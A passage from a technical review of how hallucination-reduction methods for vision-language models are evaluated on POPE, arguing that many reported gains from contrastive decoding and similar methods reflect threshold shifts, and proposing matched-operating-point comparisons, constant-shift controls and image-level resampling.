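| Chair | Yes | 2.0 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cup | Yes | 1.6 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
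| Fork | Yes | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Knife | No | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Bottle | No | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Bench | No | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Skis | No | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Zebra | No | −1.5 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −2.9 |
| **Recall** | | 5 of 5 | | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **False positives** | | 3 of 5 | | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
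| **Accuracy** | | 70% | | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Subtracting 1.0 from every original margin gives exactly the same answers as this method, and subtracting 1.4 gives better ones. A paper could still truthfully report that the method cut the hallucination rate from 60% to 20% and raised accuracy by ten points. The AUROC is 0.88 with or without the method. The method lowers the margins of absent objects slightly more than those of present ones (by 1.06 against 0.94 on average), but this difference doesn't correct any answer that subtracting 1.0 gets wrong.

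Accuracy weights misses and hallucinations equally, so for a model that leans towards "no", the constant that maximises accuracy can raise the hallucination rate. A constant equal to the average shift can depend heavily on easy questions. If a method lowers the margins of many obvious objects from 9 to 3, those answers all stay "yes", but subtracting the large average shift from every margin could turn many borderline answers into "no". For a claim about hallucination, the most direct control is therefore the constant that gives the original model the same false-positive rate as the method.

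One of Jayakumar and Thilak's methods used CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, to decide how much to lower the "yes" scores on each question. Its stronger setting reached a recall of 71.9% at a false-positive rate of about 5.6%. Their control, which lowered the scores by a fixed amount, came close to this point. Extending the line through the original model and the control to a false-positive rate of 5.6% gives a recall of about 72%, so the CLIP signal adds practically nothing at a matched false-positive rate.

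### Choosing the constant on held-out questions

In the ten-question example, the constant −1.4 works because it falls between two margins, 1.2 for the knife and 1.6 for the cup. Someone had to look at the right answers to find that gap, and it might not exist in another ten questions. If a researcher chooses a constant for its score on the test questions, that score is partly luck, and the control looks stronger than it is. Tuning a method on the test questions inflates its score in the same way.

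The remedy is to choose both the constant and the method's settings on questions that don't count towards the final result. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* reports the accuracy of its best constant on the same 9,000 questions it used to find that constant, and describes no held-out split. With one constant and so many questions, this probably raises the measured accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point, but some disputed gains are no larger. The average-shift constant avoids this problem because it is calculated without labels.

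Researchers have to separate the questions by image when they tune a threshold on one part of the data and test it on another. POPE's three splits share their photographs, so tuning on the random split and testing on the adversarial one reuses the same images. Liu and colleagues randomly divided the data 20 times, keeping each image and each group of related questions on one side. Each time, they set the threshold on 20% of the data and tested it unchanged on the rest, then averaged the results across the divisions.

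Calibrating on 20% of POPE's images still leaves a lot of noise, because that is 100 photographs with 300 absent objects per split. At a true false-positive rate of 12.1%, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so two systems matched on the calibration images may differ by a few points on the test images. A paper should report the rates that the systems reached in the test. Repeating the division into calibration and test images averages out some of this noise, but the repeats share the same images, so their spread isn't a standard error.

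Each system also needs a threshold based on its own scores. Xu and colleagues studied a method that zooms in on parts of an image and keeps each claim's highest score. Because the new score is never lower than the old one, keeping the old threshold can only add accepted claims, including false ones. In their experiments, errors exceeded the intended limit on almost every split of the data when the old threshold was kept. Resetting the threshold using the new scores fixed the problem.

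### Checks against degenerate gains

A model can have a very low hallucination rate because it has stopped working. Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Where Hallucinations Live*. They studied Liquid, a model that converts images into tokens from a fixed codebook, and set the output of its first layer's self-attention, the component through which tokens exchange information, to zero. The yes-rate on POPE fell from 78.2% to 0%. The model no longer hallucinated on any question, but it also denied every object that was present, and its answers to open-ended prompts were all empty.

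To catch such cases, Hegde and colleagues apply a two-part test to the margins. An intervention passes only if it meets both conditions:

1. The spread of the margins must not collapse. The researchers divide the standard deviation before the intervention by the standard deviation after it, separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no". Both ratios must be below 3.
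2. The average margin for "yes" questions must remain more than 0.5 logits above the average for "no" questions.

The test shows whether the margins still vary and still separate the two groups, but it can't detect a threshold shift. Subtracting 20 from every margin changes neither the spreads nor the gap between the averages, so a model that now answers "no" to every question would still pass. The test also depends on the scale of the logits. If every margin were divided by four, the model would fail the first condition, although its answers and the order of the margins would stay the same. AUROC doesn't depend on scale, and recall reveals the shift, so it makes sense to report both alongside the test.

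A separate check uses only the questions that the original model answered "yes". Penalising all of these answers equally can't change their order, so a method that ranks the correct ones above the hallucinated ones better than the original margins do must be adding information. Liu and colleagues applied this check to a spatial-relations benchmark. Their method detected errors better than confidence did among both the "yes" and the "no" answers of all three main models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. This is stronger evidence that the method adds information than its lower false-positive rate at 80% coverage.

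Researchers should also count outputs that are empty or contain neither "yes" nor "no". If the readout records these as "no", each one is scored as correct when the question is about an absent object.

### When is a change only a criterion shift?

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, proposes classifying a change as a criterion shift without a change in discrimination if d′ moves by at most 0.10 and *c* moves by more than 0.10. If d′ moves by more than 0.10, the paper has to state whether d′ or *c* changed more.

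Zhou applied this to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which assessed photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model rarely declared a building unsafe, so Zhou steered it by adding a direction associated with fear to its internal activations. The test had 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others. Before steering, the model flagged 10 of the unsafe buildings and none of the others. Afterwards, it flagged 28 of the unsafe ones, and the reported changes in d′ and *c* imply that it also flagged 10 of the others.

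The criterion fell by 1.515, from +1.354 to about −0.16, and d′ fell by 0.493, from 1.521 to about 1.03. Zhou describes this as mainly a change of criterion, with no improvement in discrimination, though under Zhou's own rule it isn't a pure criterion shift.

The fall in d′ is much less certain than three decimal places suggest. The original model had no false alarms, so its d′ depends on the correction that keeps the formula finite. If it had wrongly flagged one building, its d′ would have been 1.03 and there would have been no fall.

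A tolerance of 0.10 is too narrow even for much larger tests. With 1,500 questions of each type and rates like those of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the standard error of a single d′ is about 0.06, and the 95% interval for the difference between two independent runs is about ±0.15. Using the same questions for both systems narrows this interval but doesn't solve the problem of unequal spreads. The fixed reduction in Jayakumar and Thilak's experiment was designed as a pure threshold shift, but it moved d′ by about 0.19 and *c* by about 0.28, so it would not count as one under Zhou's rule. Comparing ROC curves avoids this mistake when the margins are available.

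### Estimating the uncertainty

POPE asks six questions about each photograph, and a dark or cluttered photograph can cause several errors at once. Treating the answers as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. If there are *m* questions per image and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error rate grows by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six questions per photograph and a correlation of 0.1 within each photograph, the variance is 1.5 times what it would be if the answers were independent, so the standard error is 22% larger. Pooling the three splits increases this inflation, because the 9,000 questions still cover only 500 photographs.

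Resampling by image, known as a cluster bootstrap, accounts for this. A researcher draws 500 images at random with replacement and includes all the questions for an image each time it is drawn. The researcher then matches the two systems again on this sample and records the difference in recall. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* resamples images 10,000 times for its intervals. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment by using 3,000 images with one claim each.

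McNemar's test suits two systems that answer the same questions. It ignores the questions on which both are right or both are wrong. If *n*₁ is the number that only the new system gets right and *n*₂ the number that only the original gets right, the statistic is:

(n₁ − n₂)² ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose that, at a matched false-positive rate, the new system recognises 70 present objects that the original misses, and the original recognises 45 that the new system misses. The statistic is 625 ÷ 115, or 5.4, with a *p*-value of 0.02. With counts of 210 and 185, the net gain is still 25 objects, but the statistic is 1.6 and the *p*-value is 0.21. The test treats questions as independent, so the bootstrap is a better choice when many questions share an image.

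A significant difference between two systems before their operating points are matched is weak evidence of better recognition. Subtracting a constant from every margin can only change answers from "yes" to "no", and for absent objects every such change corrects an error. Jayakumar and Thilak's fixed-reduction control removed about 90 false positives and could not add any, so McNemar's statistic would be about 90. That is highly significant, even though the control adds no new information.

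*MACD* (Xiao and Zhou, 2026) used McNemar's test without matching operating points. Its decoding method for video models lowered the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 40.0% to 17.0% (*p* = 0.0061), while recall fell from 96% to 90%. The reduction in hallucinations is statistically significant, but by the equal-spread formulas, the criterion moved from −0.75 to −0.16 and d′ rose only from 2.00 to 2.24. A threshold shift alone would produce both changes if the slope were about 0.67.

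### Models that expose no logits

Many commercial models return only text, so a researcher can't move their thresholds directly. Several substitutes give a rough ROC curve.

Confidence ratings are the most direct way to measure a model at several thresholds. The model rates each object from 1 (certainly absent) to 6 (certainly present) instead of answering "yes" or "no". If 60 of 100 present objects and 3 of 100 absent ones receive a 6, counting only sixes as "yes" gives a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Counting fives as well gives a second point on a graph of recall against false-positive rate, and lowering the threshold further gives up to five points between the graph's corners. This works only if the model uses enough of the scale.

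A researcher can also vary the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer "yes" only when it is certain, or whenever the object might be there. Each wording gives one operating point, and the points together form a curve. This method assumes that the wording changes only the threshold. In Laubrock's text-only experiments it also changed d′ slightly, so small differences between these curves are weak evidence that the systems differ.

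If the service allows random sampling, repeating a question many times gives an estimate of the probability of "yes". The logarithm of the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers then estimates the margin. This method works best near the threshold, because with 50 repetitions, probabilities of 0.1% and 0.001% will both usually give zero "yes" answers.

Dong and colleagues' method for text-only models needs only yes/no answers. They score each question by the strength of its evidence and plot the yes-rate against that score. A steep curve indicates high sensitivity, and the curve's position along the scale indicates the criterion. A version for images could hide more and more of an object, though the rest of the scene may still suggest what is hidden, as it does in POPEv2.

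If a model gives only one yes/no answer per question, d′ and *c* are the last resort. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* calculates them from yes/no answers about whether two photographs show the same animal. It adds up the counts for all species before calculating d′, which avoids extreme values from small groups.

### A protocol for matched comparisons

1. Use the same prompt, numerical precision, decoding rule and labels for both systems. Run 100 questions for each combination of model and prompt, and check that the readout covers the tokens the model actually produces.
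2. Save the margin, answer, label and image number for every question, for both the original and the treated system.
3. Divide the images into a calibration set and a test set. Keep all questions about an image together, including those from different POPE splits.
4. Choose the main comparison before looking at the test results. For a claim about hallucination, compare recall at the treated system's false-positive rate, and add at least one other rate in case the curves cross.
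5. Use the calibration images to choose the method's settings, the thresholds, the accuracy-maximising constant and the method's average shift. Then freeze them.
6. On the test images, plot both ROC curves and mark the operating points that the systems reach at their default thresholds.
7. Compare recall at the matched rate, and compare the treated system with all the constant-shift controls. If the frozen thresholds don't give equal rates on the test images, report the remaining difference.
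8. Check that the treated system still affirms present objects, separates the two groups of margins and writes normal answers to open-ended prompts.
9. Calculate confidence intervals for the differences by resampling images. Use McNemar's test only on matched answers, preferably with one question per image.
10. Repeat the comparison on another benchmark and on a recent model, with new thresholds for each.

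At a minimum, a paper should report:

- the model version, precision, prompt, decoding rule and readout, including the token numbers if it compares logits;
- all four confusion-matrix counts for each system and split;
- AUROC, and recall at a stated false-positive rate, with confidence intervals;
- the result of each constant-shift control, and which questions the researchers used to choose the constant;
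- the number of empty or unreadable outputs, and how the readout recorded them;
- a file with the margin, answer, label and image number for every question.

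## What remains of contrastive decoding's gains after matching?

Contrastive decoding is meant to reduce hallucinations without retraining the model. The model runs twice, once on the normal input and once on a corrupted version that should provoke hallucinations. The method then lowers the scores of tokens that the corrupted version makes likely. Papers on three such methods, VCD, ICD and SID, reported gains on POPE.

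For LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of these gains come from a lower threshold for "yes" or from using random sampling as the baseline instead of greedy decoding. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that the methods add no useful information, and SID may add some.

### How contrastive decoding works

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced VCD, which gives every token a new logit:

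**new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the original image − α × logit with the corrupted image**

The constant α sets the strength of the subtraction and is usually 1. Leng and colleagues attribute hallucinations to two biases, one toward things that usually appear together in text and one toward objects that were common in the training images. If noise hides the image, the model's output should reflect these biases, and subtracting that output should remove them.

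In one example of contrastive decoding, the model describes the colour of a black banana. With the clean photograph, "Black" has a logit of 16.72 and "Yellow" 11.27. With a noisy one, the logits are 12.57 and 14.74. At α = 1, contrastive decoding gives 20.87 and 7.80, so the lead of "Black" grows from 5.45 to 13.07. "Black" already led with the clean photograph, so this example shows the method reinforcing a correct answer, not correcting a hallucination.

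On a yes/no question, the same formula applies to the margin:

**new margin = original margin + α × (original margin − corrupted margin)**

If the corruption lowers the margin, the method pushes the answer towards "yes".

The three methods differ in what they corrupt:

- VCD (visual contrastive decoding) adds random noise to the image.
- ICD (instruction contrastive decoding) keeps the image but puts a misleading instruction before the question. One example in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) begins "You are a confused object detector".
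- SID (self-introspective decoding) leaves both inputs alone. After the model's early layers, it keeps only a few image tokens that received little attention. Huo and colleagues argue in *Self-Introspective Decoding* that removing all of them would produce hallucinations unrelated to the scene.

Other variants follow the same pattern. M3ID, for example, contrasts the model's usual output with its output when it is given no image (*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

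Subtraction can also raise the scores of absurd tokens. To prevent this, all three methods use an adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if its original probability is at least β times that of the most likely token. With the usual β of 0.1, the less likely of "Yes" and "No" is kept only if the other is at most ten times as likely, which means the original margin is within about 2.3 of zero. Contrastive decoding therefore can't correct a hallucinated "yes" with a larger margin. The median margin of LLaVA-1.5-7B's "yes" answers on POPE was 3.16, so more than half of them were above this limit.

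### The gains reported for VCD

Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP on all 27,000 POPE questions and averaged five runs. Compared with direct sampling, VCD raised accuracy in all 27 combinations of model, image collection and split, by up to 5.8 points. F1 rose by up to 7.4 points.

The false-positive (hallucination) rate, calculated here from the accuracy and recall that Leng and colleagues reported, rose in all 18 combinations for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. On the MSCOCO adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 14.8% to 21.5%. Leng and colleagues noticed that recall drove the F1 gains for these two models and interpreted this as a better ability to detect objects that are present.

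InstructBLIP did hallucinate less in all nine of its combinations. On the same split, its false-positive rate fell from 27.4% to 20.3%, with recall almost unchanged. This is a real improvement over sampling. But random sampling causes errors on both types of question, so a method that makes answers less random can improve both rates without using the image better.

The researchers also tried VCD with other decoding rules, using LLaVA-1.5 on the MSCOCO random split. The false-positive rates are again calculated from accuracy and recall.

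| Decoding rule | Accuracy, without → with VCD | Gain | False-positive rate, without → with VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 1.5 | 79.3% → 87.0% | +7.7 | 10.9% → 8.2% |
| Top 50 tokens | 83.0% → 87.5% | +4.5 | 6.5% → 8.1% |
| Top 90% of probability | 84.9% → 87.8% | +2.9 | 4.1% → 8.1% |
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 85.2% → 87.9% | +2.8 | 4.1% → 8.1% |
| Greedy | 87.1% → 88.5% | +1.4 | 2.1% → 7.6% |

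With VCD, the model reaches nearly the same operating point whatever the decoding rule, so its gain depends mostly on how random the baseline is. Compared with greedy decoding, VCD still improves accuracy by 1.4 points, but the hallucination rate more than triples.

### Greedy decoding on both sides

Yin et al. (NeurIPS 2025) used greedy decoding as the baseline for their main POPE comparison. They also built two control methods unrelated to hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

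The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Recall and the false-positive rate are arithmetic from the published accuracy and yes-rate.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| | SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% |
| | "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
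| | Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy decoding | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% |
| | "Answer Yes if possible" | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% |
| | Close calls become "yes" | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% |

VCD and SID raised the yes-rate on both sets of questions. Accuracy went up on the MSCOCO random split, where the model had leaned towards "no", and down on GQA's adversarial split, where it already leaned towards "yes". The hallucination rate rose in every case.

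Changing close calls to "yes" is the same as lowering the threshold. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 and the rule applies when they differ by less than τ, the new threshold is a margin of ln((1 − τ) ÷ (1 + τ)). The rule is therefore a constant-shift control. On the MSCOCO random split, it has a recall of 83.8% at a false-positive rate of 4.6%, while SID has a recall of 80.3% at 4.5%. So at nearly the same hallucination rate, SID recognised fewer objects than the original model with a lower threshold.

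On GQA's adversarial split, VCD's false-positive rate lies between those of greedy decoding and the close-call rule. Linear interpolation between the two on the z-scale gives a recall of 90.9% at VCD's false-positive rate, compared with VCD's actual recall of 91.3%. For Qwen-VL-Chat on the three MSCOCO splits, VCD's recall ranges from 0.8 percentage points below the interpolated value to 1.3 above it. With 1,500 present objects per split, differences this small could be chance.

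Yin and colleagues also explain why the answers shift towards "yes". When LLaVA-1.5-7B saw only the noisy images from the MSCOCO random split, its yes-rate fell to 28.2% and its accuracy to 76.7%. These figures imply a recall of 54.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The noise made the model overlook objects rather than invent them, so subtracting the noisy run pushed its answers towards "yes". In a separate example, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clean photograph. As the researchers added more noise, it counted three, then two, then none, but VCD still answered four.

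They report a similar fall in yes-rate for SID's corrupted run, but those figures can't all be right. A yes-rate of 23.6% on balanced questions limits accuracy to 73.6%, below the reported 79.0%.

The gains also disappeared on MME, which pairs yes/no questions. With greedy decoding, the original model scored 1,475 on the perception tasks, compared with 1,390 for VCD and 1,396 for SID.

### How the constraint makes sampling less random

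In the earlier cell-phone example, the wrong answer "Yes" has a probability of 8.8%, so sampling sometimes returns it. The plausibility constraint removes any answer less than one tenth as probable as the top answer. Here the top answer is "No" at 91.2%, so the cutoff is 9.12% and "Yes" is removed. The model then always answers "No", as it would with greedy decoding, even though it uses the image in the same way as before.

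To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the constraint to ordinary sampling without contrast. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO, with ICD, SID and VCD all using sampling.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| ICD | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| SID | 86.6% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
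| VCD | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

The constraint alone matches ICD on every split. Their F1 scores and yes-rates are also identical to the first decimal place on both MSCOCO and A-OKVQA. Independent random runs would rarely give such similar results, even if ICD's contrast had no effect, so the runs may have used the same random draws.

The constraint accounts for less of VCD's gains than Yin and colleagues conclude. They attribute nearly all the gains to it, but on the random split the constraint adds 1.8 points and VCD adds 4.2. The remaining 2.4 points are consistent with the shift towards "yes", which helps on this split. On the adversarial split, where that shift hurts, VCD does worse than the constraint alone.

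The constraint also brings sampling only about halfway to greedy decoding, because the model still chooses at random when the two answers have similar probabilities. Greedy decoding without contrast is at least as accurate as every sampled method on the popular and adversarial splits, and only VCD beats it on the random split.

### Replacing the correction with a constant

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the shift that contrastive decoding gives to each question is any more useful than applying the same constant shift to every question. The researchers used LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on the 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE.

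| Method | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, method | Accuracy, method's average shift as a constant | Accuracy, best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49% | 85.04% | 86.48% (+1.23) | 86.86% (+0.84) |
| ICD | 85.47% | 85.04% | 84.93% (−0.25) | 86.89% (+0.86) |
| SID | 85.47% | 85.89% | 86.43% (+0.63) | 86.89% (+0.86) |

The numbers in brackets are the constants added to every margin. The original model's accuracy differs slightly between rows because the researchers reran it for each method.

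VCD and SID became more accurate when the researchers replaced the individual shifts with their average. This is stronger evidence than the result for the best constant, because they tuned that constant on the test questions. For ICD, using the average lowered accuracy by 0.11 points, or about ten answers.

The published yes-rates also give each method's operating point. The original model had a recall of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.7%. VCD raised these to 83.2% and 13.2%, and SID raised them to 80.2% and 8.4%, while ICD lowered them to 75.0% and 5.0%. Only ICD reduced hallucinations, and it also recognised fewer of the objects that were present.

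SID's gain of 0.42 points over greedy decoding amounts to 38 more correct answers out of 9,000. SID correctly said yes to about 154 more questions about present objects, but it also hallucinated about 116 more absent ones. Because POPE's three splits repeat the same questions about present objects, the 154 are about 51 different questions counted three times. The gain is therefore uncertain, and it doesn't come from fewer hallucinations.

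This comparison is still not fully matched, because the paper reports accuracy but not yes-rates for the constants. A constant that gave the original model VCD's yes-rate of 48.2% would allow a direct comparison.

### Does the correction single out hallucinations?

A useful correction should push hallucinated "yes" answers further towards "no" than correct ones. Bendre and colleagues tested this on the questions that the original model answered "yes". For each method, they calculated the probability that it pushed a random hallucination further from "yes" than a random correct answer. This probability, called the selectivity AUC, is 0.5 if the shift is unrelated to hallucination.

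| Method | Selectivity AUC (95% interval) | Average shift, hallucinations | Average shift, correct "yes" answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The researchers then checked whether the test could detect a shift that depended on the image. They trained a probe on the model's internal activations to estimate whether the object was present, and built an "oracle" shift that penalised "yes" when the probe indicated that the object was absent. The oracle's AUC was between 0.885 and 0.889. They also added small amounts of a selective shift to each method's own shift. For VCD, an addition of 0.15 logits was enough for the test to detect, although VCD's own shifts have an average size of 3.64.

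These checks are strong evidence that VCD's shift isn't selective on these questions. They are weaker evidence against selectivity in ICD and SID, because the test did find it there. Bendre and colleagues discount SID's result because it pushes both groups towards "yes". But a threshold change can cancel a push that both groups share, so only the remaining difference matters, and SID raised the margins of correct answers by 1.50 more on average.

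That difference doesn't prove that SID adds information, either. If a method doubled every margin, each shift would equal the original margin. Correct answers usually have higher margins than hallucinations, so the AUC of the shifts would be above 0.5 even though the order of the answers would stay the same. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the ROC curves of the original and adjusted margins.

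Bendre and colleagues also point out that hallucination status explains less than 3% of the variance in SID's shifts. This adds little evidence because only 261 of the 3,714 "yes" answers were hallucinations. With so few hallucinations, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to roughly 3% of the variance if both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The oracle would explain only about 16%.

The test is also limited because it leaves out the questions the model answered "no". VCD's average shift was +1.23 over all 9,000 questions but about +3.6 over the "yes" answers, which implies an average of about −0.4 over the "no" answers. These averages show that the shift varies with the original answer, although the paper describes it as a uniform translation of the margin. Replacing the shift with a constant is a good test of whether this variation improves accuracy, but it isn't evidence that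 the shift is uniform.

The paper also traces the correction through the network's layers. From layer 8, a probe could detect whether the object was present, and from layer 12, whether the model would hallucinate. VCD's average shift on hallucinations peaked at layer 19, and later layers removed more than four fifths of that peak. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that this delay isn't decisive, since a late correction can still use information from earlier layers. The whole margin analysis covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B.

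### Captions against greedy decoding

Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 MSCOCO images. The table shows the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. VCD and SID used sampling, with β at 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
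| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. Sampling with the constraint is a fairer baseline for VCD and SID because it differs from them only in having no contrast. VCD did worse than this baseline on every model. SID did worse on the two 2025 models and 1.6 points better on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 2.2 points for a single score.

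Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the contrastive methods. Hallucinations appeared in 21.6% of captions without either method, 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. The two papers' figures for greedy captions differ so much that only comparisons within each paper make sense.

In another control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers from a normal distribution with a similar mean and spread. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 57.2% of captions contained hallucinations with VCD, compared with 51.4% with its random substitute. For SID, the figures were 51.8% and 51.5%. The paper doesn't make clear whether each candidate token received its own random number. If all the candidates at a step received the same one, softmax would cancel it and the control would be the same as sampling with the constraint, but VCD's correction would still have done no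 better than the substitute.

The researchers also found that, among the object words that ended up in the captions, all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them, on all three models. This result is less damaging than it seems, because the model's choice of word depends only on the differences between scores. A hallucinated word can gain score and still become less likely if the correct word gains more.

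Their figures for the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step allow a rough check. SID raised the logits of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones on all three models, by average differences of 0.70, 0.34 and 0.66. For VCD and ICD, the differences were smaller than 0.1 and favored real objects in some cases and hallucinated ones in others. The averages pool words from different steps, so they don't show how words competing at the same step ranked. But they fit the selectivity results, where SID also looked more promising than VCD.

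### Tests without a yes/no threshold

The VCD, ICD and SID teams don't seem to have published a reply to these critiques. The closest thing to one comes from other researchers. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts that yes/no scores can mislead and tests the methods on questions with five options instead. In the main version, only one of the five objects is in the image. Raising the scores of all five options equally can't change the answer. The tests also leave out the plausibility constraint. They use 2,000 questions, each about a different MSCOCO image.

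The table includes AvisC, a fourth contrastive method, which according to *Octopus* (2025) aims to reduce biased attention.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| VCD | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

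VCD lowered accuracy on all four models, which agrees with the earlier critiques. SID and AvisC raised it on all four. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID corrected 288 answers and introduced 81 errors, while AvisC corrected 255 and introduced 15. A change in the threshold for "yes" can't explain these gains.

A different bias might explain the remaining gains. InstructBLIP-13B scored 21.8% where random guessing would give 20%, although InstructBLIP models recognise everyday objects quite well in other tests. The multiple-choice format must have caused many of its errors. For example, if a model tends to choose certain answer positions, this tendency will probably appear in both the normal and the corrupted run, and subtraction will reduce it. The model would then score higher without recognising objects any better. Testing each question with the options in every order would help show whether the gains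 come from less position bias or better recognition.

Accuracy also depends on the strength of the contrast, α. When Chen and colleagues raised α from 1 to 3 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.2% with ICD and from 83.1% to 87.2% with AvisC, but fell from 81.5% to 77.2% with SID and from 69.2% to 63.3% with VCD. Strengthening ICD's correction helped because the correction, though small, favoured the right object on 93.6% of the questions. A correction can therefore contain useful information even when it is too small to change many POPE answers.

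AvisC also improved on the baseline in Chen and colleagues' yes/no tests, raising recall from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowering the false-positive rate from 8.1% to 7.0%. A threshold change alone can't do both, but the baseline looks weak. Bendre and colleagues measured a recall of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on MSCOCO. If Chen and colleagues used the same model and questions, greedy decoding beats AvisC on both measures.

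Results on newer models with greedy decoding are mixed. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested VCD on open-ended questions. Some asked for the name of a dish, and others were questions blind people had asked about their own photographs. The table shows five of the models they tested. The scores for the blind users' questions measure agreement with human answers.

| Model | Dishes, original → VCD | Blind users' questions, original → VCD |
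|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.4% → 28.3% | 26.3 → 24.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.9% → 38.2% | 19.4 → 16.4 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 43.0% → 43.6% | 29.2 → 25.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17.1% → 19.1% | 24.4 → 22.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9% → 57.0% | 37.5 → 35.4 |

VCD improved dish recognition for four of the five models. Neither sampling nor a yes/no threshold can explain this, so the contrast may help with some fine-grained distinctions. But all five models scored lower with VCD on the blind users' questions.

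They also declined less often when a photograph didn't contain the information needed to answer. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral declined 25.3% of unanswerable questions without VCD and 6.0% with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the plausibility constraint, which can remove the option of declining before the contrast has any effect. An invented answer may be worse than no answer for someone who can't check the photograph.

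## Do other interventions do more than make the model say "yes" less often?

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's scores after the model computes them. Other methods intervene inside the model. One moves attention away from the system prompt, another reads the answer from an earlier layer, and a third, CAST, adds fixed vectors to the output of some attention heads. Papers on all three methods report higher accuracy and less yes-bias.

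For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a higher threshold for "yes" could explain the results of the first two methods. CAST may also improve recognition slightly, but its published counts are consistent with no improvement.

### What a plain threshold change looks like

Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine corrections of their own on POPE's adversarial split, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most lower the "yes" scores by an amount that depends on a sign of uncertainty, such as a poor match between the image and the object's name according to CLIP. One contrasts the image with a noisy copy, as VCD does. Another, uniform suppression, lowers every "yes" score by the same amount and is the control from the earlier comparison of operating points.

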